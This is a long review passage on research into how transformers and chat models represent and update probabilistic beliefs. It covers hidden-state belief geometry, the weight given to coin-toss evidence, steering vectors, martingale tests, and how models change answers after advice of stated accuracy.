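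The precision at 20 symbols is less certain than the table suggests. In a comparison of network types, the same paper gives a transformer's error on this task as 0.049 bits, about 650 times the error in the table. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of a smaller model in the comparison, but that model has 2.7 million parameters and the one in the table has 2.68 million.

Their check on the whole distribution also has a problem. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the share of probability in the wrong place) of 0.018. But Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.0074 here. At least one of the reported figures must therefore be wrong or come from a different measurement. Even an error of 0.049 bits would be far smaller than the feed-forward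 network's 0.4, so the transformer tracks the hidden state. However, the claims of near-perfect precision need to be replicated.

### What the hidden states contain

A correct prediction doesn't fully reveal the belief behind it. Someone who is sure a coin is fair and someone who thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the belief from a model's output by having it continue the same sequence many times. The distribution of the share of ones across the completed sequences is the model's belief about the underlying rate. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, this distribution closely followed the exact posterior for their small transformer.

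A more direct check is to look for the belief in the model's hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models. They then fitted a linear regression from the transformer's hidden state to the exact belief about which state the Markov model is in. With three possible states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one of their processes, the exact beliefs form a fractal in this triangle, and the regression recovered it from the transformer's 64-number hidden states. The fractal also appeared in data the regression had not seen, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

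In another process, different beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the model matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The hidden states therefore held more information about the process than the model needed to predict the next token.

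### A direction without an amount

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) examines whether hidden states indicate how strong the evidence is or only which way it points. The study used 45 two-layer transformers with hidden states of 16 numbers.

Their sequences consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause and the other two for its effects, and each has the value + or −. The cause is + half the time, and each effect independently matches it with probability p. There are three contexts, with different symbols and with p set to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If the effects come first, the model has to infer the cause from them. For each model, Mohammadpour and Franke chose one context where they never trained it to predict the cause after both effects. They then tested whether it could apply what it had learned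 in the other two contexts.

In log-odds, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount, λ = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.8, λ is 1.39.

| Effects seen | Exact log-odds that the cause is + | Exact probability (p = 0.8) | Position along the belief direction after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| + and + | 2λ | 94% | positive |
| + | λ | 80% | positive |
| + and − | 0 | 50% | zero |
| − | −λ | 20% | negative |
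| − and − | −2λ | 6% | negative |

After the attention step, the models' hidden states have a direction that represents belief about the cause, but they take only three values along it, while the exact belief takes five. One + and two +'s put the hidden state at about the same point because attention roughly averages the vectors of the two symbols. Averaging two equal values gives the same value, and opposite values cancel out.

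### How the amount comes back

LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales the hidden state to a fixed size just before the output, restores most of the missing amount. The hidden state also records which of the three variables have appeared, in different directions from the belief and with larger numbers. The vectors for the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. When a second effect arrives, this part of the hidden state therefore shrinks while the belief part stays the same. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller total, which makes the belief part larger.

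Suppose the belief part has length 1 and the perpendicular part shrinks from 4 to 2. The total length falls from 4.1 to 2.2, so rescaling makes the belief part about 1.8 times as large as it was after one effect. The exactly correct factor would be 2, because Bayes' rule adds log-odds and doubling the average of two effects gives their sum. If the effects disagree, the belief part is zero and stays zero after rescaling.

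In the held-out context, the models' log-odds were correct after one effect but fell short of 2λ after two. The hidden state shrank only 67% as much there as in the other contexts. The models generalized the direction of the evidence to this context better than its amount.

Mohammadpour and Franke also steered the models along the belief direction. If this direction represents belief about the cause, steering along it should change the predictions for both the cause and the effect that hasn't appeared yet. With p = 0.8, raising the cause's probability from 50% to 80% should raise that effect's probability to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The two predictions moved together approximately as Bayes' rule requires, most accurately for p = 0.9, so the vector did more than make one symbol more likely.

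This result matters for probes in larger models. A researcher who looked only at the belief direction after attention would conclude that the model can't distinguish 80% from 94%, even though its output differs between the two. The missing information is in other directions of the same hidden state, and the model later combines it with the information in the belief direction.

The task is still very limited. The models never have to combine more than two effects, so the mechanism might not work for ten. The cause is also less hidden than it sounds, because it appears as a symbol in every group and the models learn to predict it. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the data can't establish that the symbol they call the cause is really a cause, since other causal arrangements would produce the same sequences.

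### What carries over to language models

The experiments establish that a transformer can compute and hold something close to an exact posterior, but not that every transformer trained on such a task will. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a model could work out if a code on 16 symbols was arbitrary or shifted every input by the same number. When each symbol always stood for the same number, the entropy error was 0.12 bits. When the symbols changed meaning in every sequence and a key at the start gave their meanings, the error was 1.28 bits, and a model 112 times larger still had an error of 1.17 bits. A separate model learned to read the key perfectly, so the difficulty lay in using the key for arithmetic.

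Dalal and colleagues also gave five general chat models a puzzle in which a code might work in both directions, so that if 3 gives 9, then 9 gives 3. The chat models' errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 for a small transformer trained on the puzzle. The chat models were not trained on the task, and their figures are rough because they come from partial token probabilities or 20 samples per question. Even so, the small transformer's precision can't be used to predict how a chat model will perform.

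In models trained on ordinary text, researchers have mostly looked for similar structures in the hidden states. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, found a direction in several such models that correlates with the entropy of the next-token prediction. When they removed it from one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the model's Bayesian-like behaviour didn't deteriorate in proportion. Researchers can therefore read uncertainty from this direction, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that these models compute true posteriors for language.

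Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the triangle of beliefs and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of three random groups passed either test. Levinson steered the model with only one of the five, because the corner labels for the other four were too unreliable to score the results. Steering with that group scored 0.42, the highest of any group, but steering with a random group scored 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

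In the most suggestive case, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three invented people and expressed its hidden state as a mixture of three vectors, one for each person. The weight on the right person rose from one third to 0.95. It should rise, but we can't tell whether it should reach 0.95, because the statements have no known likelihoods. Testing the size of the change in a chat model requires evidence with known probabilities, such as a series of coin tosses.

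## Coin tosses and the weight of a belief

Suppose a coin has an unknown but fixed chance of landing heads. An ideal observer that starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After one head in two tosses this is 2/4, or 0.5. After 20 heads in 40 tosses it is 21/42, which is also 0.5, but this second prediction has far more evidence behind it and should be much harder to change. One more head moves the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51.

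*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this task to measure how firmly chat models hold a prediction. It tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The three small ones are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. These are general models that are given the task only in the prompt, unlike the tiny transformers trained on a single puzzle.

### Content and weight

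Li and colleagues define the content of a model's belief as what the model predicts now, and its weight as the number of new tosses the belief is worth. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses "weight of evidence" differently, to mean the change in log-odds that a finding produces.

To measure weight, the researchers give a model evidence with a proportion π of heads, add m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and record the new prediction. They repeat this with different proportions and fit a linear formula:

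p = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope a shows how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, and S shows how strongly the prediction responds to the new tosses. The weight is

w = m · a / S

For an ideal observer, w equals the number of old tosses:

1. The old tosses contain nπ heads and the new ones mκ, so the prediction after both is (nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2).
2. The slope on π is a = n / (n + m + 2), and the slope on κ is S = m / (n + m + 2).
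3. Dividing one by the other gives a / S = n / m, so w = n.

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78 and S is 0.20. If a model's slopes were both 0.4 instead, its weight would be 16, so each old toss would count a quarter as much as a new one.

The result hardly depends on the observer's prior. If the observer believes that the chance of heads is fixed and the tosses are independent, only the total number of heads, nπ + mκ, matters. A small change in π therefore has n/m times the effect of an equal change in κ, whatever the prior. Squeezing all of a model's answers towards 50% also leaves w unchanged, because it shrinks both slopes by the same factor. The drawback is that a model that barely responds to any tosses can still have a weight of exactly n, since w only compares the effect of old tosses with that of new ones.

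### Setting a belief and reading it

The researchers set beliefs in six ways.

| Method | What the model receives | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | All n tosses in order, as H or T | n |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | n |
| Stated rate | A source's figure for the chance of heads, and how accurate the source has been | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain chance of heads | Unlimited |
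| Steering | A record, plus a vector added to its hidden states | Same as the record |
| Copied states | A record of 8 tosses, with hidden states copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

Each belief is measured in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to the token H rather than T after the words "Next outcome:". The estimate is the model's numerical answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely the next toss is to be heads. An ideal observer's continuation and estimates would agree because they would all come from one belief.

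Different readings of a small model's belief often disagree. Llama-3.1-8B's continuation follows the proportion of heads in a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74, but it follows a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. When the model is asked the hundred-toss question, its estimate follows the record with a slope of only 0.02 and the stated rate with a slope of 0.99. Asking the next-toss question instead raises the slope for the record to 0.43. A researcher who used only one of these readings could conclude that the model had ignored evidence that clearly affects another reading.

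### Weights in the small models

The table gives weights for the next-toss question, measured with 16 new tosses.

| Evidence | Ideal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Record of 64 | 64 | 17 | 32 | 20 |
| Summary of 8 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| Summary of 64 | 64 | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| Stated rate | Depends on the source | 54 | 10 | 23 |
| Instruction | Unlimited | 49 | 48 | Not revised |

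Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B give a record of eight tosses about the right weight, but they and Gemma-3-12B all underweight a record of 64 tosses by a factor of two to four. When the models are given a summary instead, the sample size makes little difference. Raising the stated number of tosses from 8 to 64 increases the weight by a factor of 1.7 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B and slightly reduces it in Llama-3.1-8B. The models' estimates do follow the proportion of heads in the summary almost exactly.

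The hundred-toss question gives different weights. A summary of 64 tosses counts as 52 to 72 tosses, but this near match seems to be a coincidence, because a summary of eight counts as 71 in Llama-3.1-8B and more than 20 in the other two models. The weight of the stated rate changes even more. In Qwen3-8B it rises from 10 to 288, and in Llama-3.1-8B no amount of contrary evidence in the experiment moves the model away from the stated rate.

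Layout also affects how strongly the models respond to new tosses. When 16 new tosses follow a 64-toss record on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation responds to them with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for an ideal observer. When the same tosses continue the record's line, the slope is zero. For Qwen3-8B, the slope is 0.71 with a separate line and 0.08 with the same line. New evidence moves the small models' estimates about twice as far when it is given as a count instead of a list.

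### Equal estimates that move apart

Li and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the formula. They found records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other. They then added 16 new tosses to each, with either 25% or 75% heads. The table shows the difference between the two resulting estimates, in percentage points.

| Model | After a record | After a summary |
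|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 15 |
| Ideal observer | 10 | 10 |

An estimate based on a summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as an equal estimate based on a record. This fits the summary's lower weight in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the record and the summary have almost the same weight (17 and 19). The difference arises there because the model squeezes its estimates more after a record, and w is designed to ignore squeezing. Llama-3.1-8B's record-based estimate moves by nearly the right amount, although old tosses count for only about a quarter as much as new ones. Judging how easily a model will change its answer therefore requires measuring the movement as well as the weight.

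### Larger models and written counts

Larger size did not reduce the error in the nine open models. The average error was a factor of 2.1 in both the small models and those with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and a factor of 2.5 in the three largest. Depending on the model and the question, a record of 64 tosses had a weight between 20 and 53, while a summary of 64 tosses had a weight between 9 (in the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5) and 151 (in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8).

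Some proprietary models do much better. With its reasoning mode switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave them a weight of 67 to 72 as a record and 39 to 49 as a summary. These figures come from typed replies to a slightly different prompt, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

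Open models can also get the weight right if they reason in writing first. Li and colleagues tested this on three of the larger ones, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B. When these models answered directly, a record of 64 was worth 17 to 30 and a summary was worth 16 to 107. After reasoning, both were worth 58 to 67. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They sometimes miscounted a long record, and their answer then usually matched the wrong count. For Qwen3.8-27B, it did so in 179 of the 183 cases where the written and true counts implied different answers.

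The researchers tested whether counting aloud helps a small model use the proportion of heads in a 64-toss record. With counting, the slope of Qwen3-8B's estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.96. Llama-3.1-8B's slope was never higher than 0.41 after counting, so writing out the counts may not be enough for every small model. The researchers didn't measure weights after reasoning in any small model.

### Beliefs without evidence behind them

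A steering vector can give a model the same prediction as a record of tosses would, without providing any tosses. Li and colleagues built one by subtracting the average hidden state for records with 25% heads from the average for records with 75% heads. They added or subtracted this vector once, at the last few tokens of a 16-toss record. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the continuation changed by about as much as it does between real records with 25% and 75% heads, and in one setting by 50% more.

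They then added either 16 new tosses or an equally long neutral passage about a town library. The table shows how much of the steered difference remained when they steered four tokens, at a quarter and at half of the model's depth.

| Model | Source of the belief | Left after 16 tosses | Left after the neutral passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering | 7% and 12% | 156% and 166% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Real record | 42% | 90% |
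| Qwen3-8B | Steering | 16% and 24% | 100% and 107% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real record | 43% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Steering | 61% and 34% | 60% and 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Real record | 29% | 80% |

An ideal observer with 16 old tosses would keep 53% of its earlier belief after 16 new ones. In the two small models, new tosses removed most of the steered belief and the neutral passage removed none of it, so the new evidence caused the drop, not the extra text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the passage even strengthened the belief. Li and colleagues suggest that it drew attention away from the real tosses, leaving the steered tokens with more influence.

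Qwen3.8-27B kept more of the steered belief than of a real one. This might be because three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, but it is the only model of this type that the researchers steered. Part of the loss in this model also has little to do with evidence, since at a quarter of the depth, the new tosses removed no more of the belief than the library passage did.

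Steering at every token works differently. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and steered it towards or away from that persona. The log-odds of an answer in character closely followed

log-odds = b + s·u + r·N^q

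Here b reflects the model's starting tendency, u is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The exponent q is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

In this formula, steering acts like a change in the prior. It adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the model has seen. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73% and one of 5% to 12%. More evidence can outweigh this shift but never removes it. Li and colleagues found the same constant offset in Llama-3.1-8B when they kept their coin vector in place at every token. In Qwen3-8B, constant steering also reduced the slope of the response to 16 new tosses from 0.67 to 0.10.

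A steered model can therefore give the intended answer but then abandon it at the first contrary evidence, or respond too little to such evidence, depending on how the steering is applied. Most steering experiments check only the immediate answer.

### Do the models re-read their evidence?

Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer but no count of the evidence behind it. Each time a model answers, it makes a new estimate from the text it can still attend to. On this account, a belief steered once is fragile because the text contains no tosses to support it when the model makes its next estimate.

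In their most direct test, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 tosses and blocked everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The last 16 tosses could still attend to the first 48, so the model could have stored a running count there. The weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, and the record's effect on the current prediction fell to about a third of its original size. The model evidently needs to attend to the early tosses directly.

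This is good evidence that the model gets the proportion of heads by re-reading the tosses, but weaker evidence about how it gets the amount of evidence. The formula for w contains the slope on the old evidence, so w falls whenever that evidence becomes harder to read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect a separate store of weight. Hiding only the first 16 tosses, a quarter of the record, changed neither the prediction's slope nor the weight, so Llama-3.1-8B seems to make little use of those tosses even when they are visible.

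They also looked for a stored weight in the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the average difference between the hidden states for records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to those for an 8-toss record. The short record's weight stayed between 3 and 5, compared with 17 for the long one. Copying hidden states from the end of the long record into the short one didn't raise its weight either. These null results make it unlikely that the model simply stores the weight at the end of the record, but it could still spread a count over many tokens.

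*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) did find counts in hidden states. Probes trained to read the number of heads and the number of tosses so far from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reached an R² of 0.9998. Much of that accuracy probably comes from position in the text, because both numbers grow as the record gets longer. Probes for the proportion of heads reached only 0.90 and 0.78.

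Their patching experiment is more informative. They copied a small part of the hidden state between Qwen2.5-7B runs with different counts, and this moved the prediction 85–88% of the way towards the other run's. Copying random parts had almost no effect. The hidden state therefore contains something related to the counts that affects the prediction. But the copied states came from layers 24 and 26 of 28, where the prediction may be nearly complete, and Chlon and colleagues didn't add new tosses afterwards. The model could still rebuild the count from the text every time. A stronger test would be to copy the state from a record of 64 tosses into a run with 8 tosses and the same proportion of heads, then check whether new tosses move the prediction less.

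The effect of written reasoning fits the re-reading account, since the final answer follows the written count even when that count is wrong. But this effect mainly shows that the models can do the calculation in writing, not how they produce a direct answer.

The account also leaves too much unexplained. A summary states the number of tosses in digits, which should be easy to re-read, yet small models nearly ignore that number and some larger ones give it too much weight. Before testing the three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the small models, which gave 21 checks across the three. Eight held, six failed and seven were impossible to evaluate. The predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would matter held in five of six checks, but predictions about the pattern of the effect held in only three of the eight that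 could be evaluated.

### Earlier coin-flip tests

Earlier studies mostly compared a model's next prediction with that of an ideal observer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to continue sentences about coin tosses. Every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling a base model that the coin was biased hardly helped, and it usually gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing example tosses worked much better. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest one reason why stating the bias hardly helped. Gupta and colleagues measured the continuation, which in Llama-3.1-8B barely responds to a stated rate. The model might have reported the bias correctly if they had asked it for an estimate.

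Gupta and colleagues also gave the models 100 tosses in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule that gives older tosses less weight. At each toss, it multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. If γ is 1, old tosses keep their full weight, but if it is lower, the total count settles at 1 / (1 − γ), so the belief can't rest on more than that many tosses for long.

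For Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.88 in the base version and 0.47 in the chat version, which gives limits of about 8.4 and 1.9 tosses. Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayes' rule to poor priors, not faulty updating. That is hard to reconcile with the chat version's γ, which means that each new toss roughly halves the weight of the earlier ones. But the coin in their experiment did change, and discounting old tosses is sensible when a coin changes. When Li and colleagues told the models that the chance was fixed and used a different layout, the same chat model gave a 64-toss record a weight of 17, so neither 1.9 nor 17 is a general property of the model.

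In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin tosses, one per turn of a conversation. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. Small models also gave visibly different predictions when all the tosses arrived in one prompt. Samanta and colleagues note that a single next-toss probability doesn't reveal the full belief behind it. The weight measurement is meant to capture what that probability leaves out.

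### Martingale tests

Bayes' rule also constrains how a belief can change before new evidence arrives. An ideal observer that has seen one head in two tosses will predict heads with probability 0.6 if the next toss is a head and 0.4 if it is a tail. It considers the two outcomes equally likely, so its expected next prediction is still 0.5. Its predictions therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. If a model's predictions drift on average as it generates imaginary tosses, it is changing its belief without evidence.

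Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. They gave each model 50 tosses and let it generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of an ideal observer over 25 generated tosses, but they failed more often over 100. All but one model clearly failed a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from examples is not Bayesian. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same principle to measure entrenchment, by checking how well a model's starting belief predicts how that belief later changes.

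A model can pass the basic test without giving evidence the right weight. For example, a model that always predicted 50% would pass because its predictions would never drift, but it wouldn't have learned anything.

Falck and colleagues came closer to measuring weight in a further test. They generated many continuations of the same record and measured how much the proportion of heads varied between them. This variation should shrink as a model sees more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B, while Mistral-7B came closer to the right rate. The measure is noisy because each continuation was only half as long as the record. At that length, about two thirds of the variance would come from chance in the generated tosses, even for an ideal observer. Aswadi and colleagues later used the idea behind this test to recover the beliefs of small transformers.

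Chlon and colleagues responded that such violations matter only if they make predictions worse. Rearranging the same tosses changes a model's prediction, which should never happen under Bayes' rule, but this may make predictions only slightly worse. After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's average loss was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than an ideal observer's, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. But after 256 tosses, almost any sensible method predicts the observed proportion of heads, so a small gap at that point shows that the belief's content is right but reveals little about its weight. The two papers are compatible, since a model can predict well on average and still revise its beliefs by the wrong amount.

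### What a coin leaves out

A coin has one unknown quantity, its probability of landing heads, and the numbers of heads and tails contain everything relevant about it. Every toss is independent and equally informative. Documents and opinions, however, differ in reliability and often repeat one another, so they have no natural unit for counting. For them, a weight of "20 observations" would have to mean 20 copies of some reference piece of evidence.

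Even with coins, the weight depends on how much new evidence the researcher adds. In Qwen3.8-27B's continuation, a record of 64 tosses counted as 15 tosses when Li and colleagues added 8 new ones, 21 when they added 16, and 27 when they added 32. An ideal observer would count it as 64 each time. A single weight therefore describes one experiment, not a fixed quantity inside the model.

All these beliefs also came from the prompt or from steering. When a model answers a factual question from knowledge stored in its parameters, it has no record in the text to re-read, so Li and colleagues' proposed explanation can't apply in the same form. They suggest fine-tuning two copies of a model until they make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. Giving both copies the same contrary evidence would show whether knowledge stored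 in the parameters has a measurable weight of its own.

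## Weighing advice against a first answer

To test how a model weighs evidence against what it learned in training, researchers need evidence of known strength, such as advice with a stated accuracy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models such advice after the models had answered a question. The figures come from the July 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

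### A second turn with the first answer shown or hidden

The main model was Gemma 3 12B. Each question asked for the latitude of a city and gave two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma answered about 76% correctly. The researchers measured its confidence by the token probabilities of "a" and "b", after temperature scaling on 40,000 other questions (ECE 0.09, AUROC 0.88).

In the second turn, the prompt told Gemma that another language model had given an answer, and how often that model was right on these questions. Gemma could then keep or change its own answer. The researchers varied three things:

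- Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".
- The advice opposed the first answer, agreed with it, or was itself replaced by "xx".
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

There were 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could give whatever advice a condition required.

A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next except the text in the prompt, so replacing Gemma's first answer with "xx" removes all record of it, though Gemma still has the question and the knowledge it used the first time. This design would not work with people, because they remember what they answered and how sure they felt.

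Bayes' rule gives the right response to advice. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if Gemma were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7. Gemma's odds should therefore fall to 12 to 7, which is 63% confidence. If the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence should rise to 90%. With two options, an ideal observer changes its answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Seeing its first answer again should make no difference.

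### Two errors in opposite directions

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma changed about one in eight hidden answers, probably because of randomness in sampling, and never changed a visible one.

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for favouring an option because one has already chosen it. The bias also affected confidence. Without advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 21 percentage points higher than the ideal observer's when the answer was visible, and nearly equal to it when the answer was hidden.

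Opposing advice had the reverse effect, leaving Gemma's confidence 30 points too low when its first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out and confidence was 9 points too high. A test that always showed the first answer, as ordinary conversations do, would have missed most of the overreaction to advice.

The clearest evidence of overreaction comes from a larger run with the first answer hidden and 10,000 questions per condition. For each level of opposing advice, the researchers found the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to keep or change its answer.

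| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Switching point, ideal observer | Switching point, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information. Gemma still abandoned most answers it had given with less than 77% confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change an ideal observer would make. With the answer hidden, the average ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for agreeing advice. With the answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0 after subtracting the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. At a ratio of 2.58, the example's 80% confidence would fall to about 37%, instead of the ideal observer's 63%.

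The researchers conclude that Gemma gives too much weight to contradiction and about the right weight to agreement. But a confidence of 80% can rise by only 20 points, which limits the ratio of actual to correct change when advice agrees. Suppose a model doubles the weight of all advice in log-odds and hears from an adviser with 90% accuracy. If the adviser agrees, confidence rises from 80% to 99.7% instead of 97.3%, which is 1.14 times the correct change. If the adviser disagrees, it falls to 5% instead of 31%, which is 1.53 times the correct change. A ratio near 1 for agreeing advice is therefore weak evidence that the model weighs it correctly. In a follow-up with four-option questions, a regression that avoids this ceiling still showed opposing advice having almost twice the weight of agreeing advice (3.13 against 1.66), so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

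### Is the model just copying its answer?

Gemma might keep a visible answer by copying it, without processing the question again. To test this, the researchers used a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even one of two numbers, and presented the wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones. It must therefore also be using the question, though it might copy more when it is unsure.

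Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge stored in the parameters. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the prompt contained both the answer and the facts behind it. Gemma still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2% versus 33.2%). The preprint's main text describes this bias as no smaller than the original, but a figure caption calls it significantly smaller.

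In the third control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias applies only to the model's own answers. However, the prompt also listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to disregard its answer. Stating an accuracy similar to Gemma's would have made the comparison fairer.

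### Results for other models

Three larger models showed the same bias towards visible answers. The ratios in the table are for hidden answers.

| Model | Changed after opposing advice, hidden | Changed after opposing advice, visible | Ratio, opposing | Ratio, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
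| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | no token probabilities | no token probabilities |

GPT-4o gave up its first answer almost as often when that answer was visible as when it was hidden. The two OpenAI models also got harder questions, in which the wrong latitude was much closer to the right one.

The only other small model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, scored near chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers instead asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%), and the stated accuracy of the advice had no significant effect. The evidence that small models overreact to contradiction in this test therefore comes only from Gemma 3 12B.

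### Should a model take a stated accuracy at face value?

The ideal observer in this study believes the stated accuracy and assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to Gemma's. A careful reasoner might doubt both assumptions. Suppose the adviser's stated accuracy is 70%, but there is an even chance that its true accuracy is 50%. The advice should then count as 60% accurate, and if it disagrees with the first answer, a confidence of 80% should fall only to 73%.

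Gemma was also told in the prompt that the adviser had learned from the same data, so the two would probably share some mistakes. Suppose Gemma is right on 80% of questions and the adviser on 70%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 of every 100 questions, and Gemma is right on 24 of those 38 (63%). If shared errors reduce the disagreements to 28, Gemma is right on 19 of them (68%). Shared errors also mean that agreement raises the chance that Gemma is right to 85% instead of 90%. Both doubts are reasons for smaller changes than the ideal observer's, so they make Gemma's overreaction look worse.

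Smaller models hardly use the stated accuracy at all. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to four-option MMLU questions for Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They chose one option per question, right or wrong, and had the model reason and answer up to 500 times with and without a hint towards it. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, its hint should change the option's log-odds by

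log(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25%, the accuracy of guessing, and negative below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the hinted option when the source's stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%.

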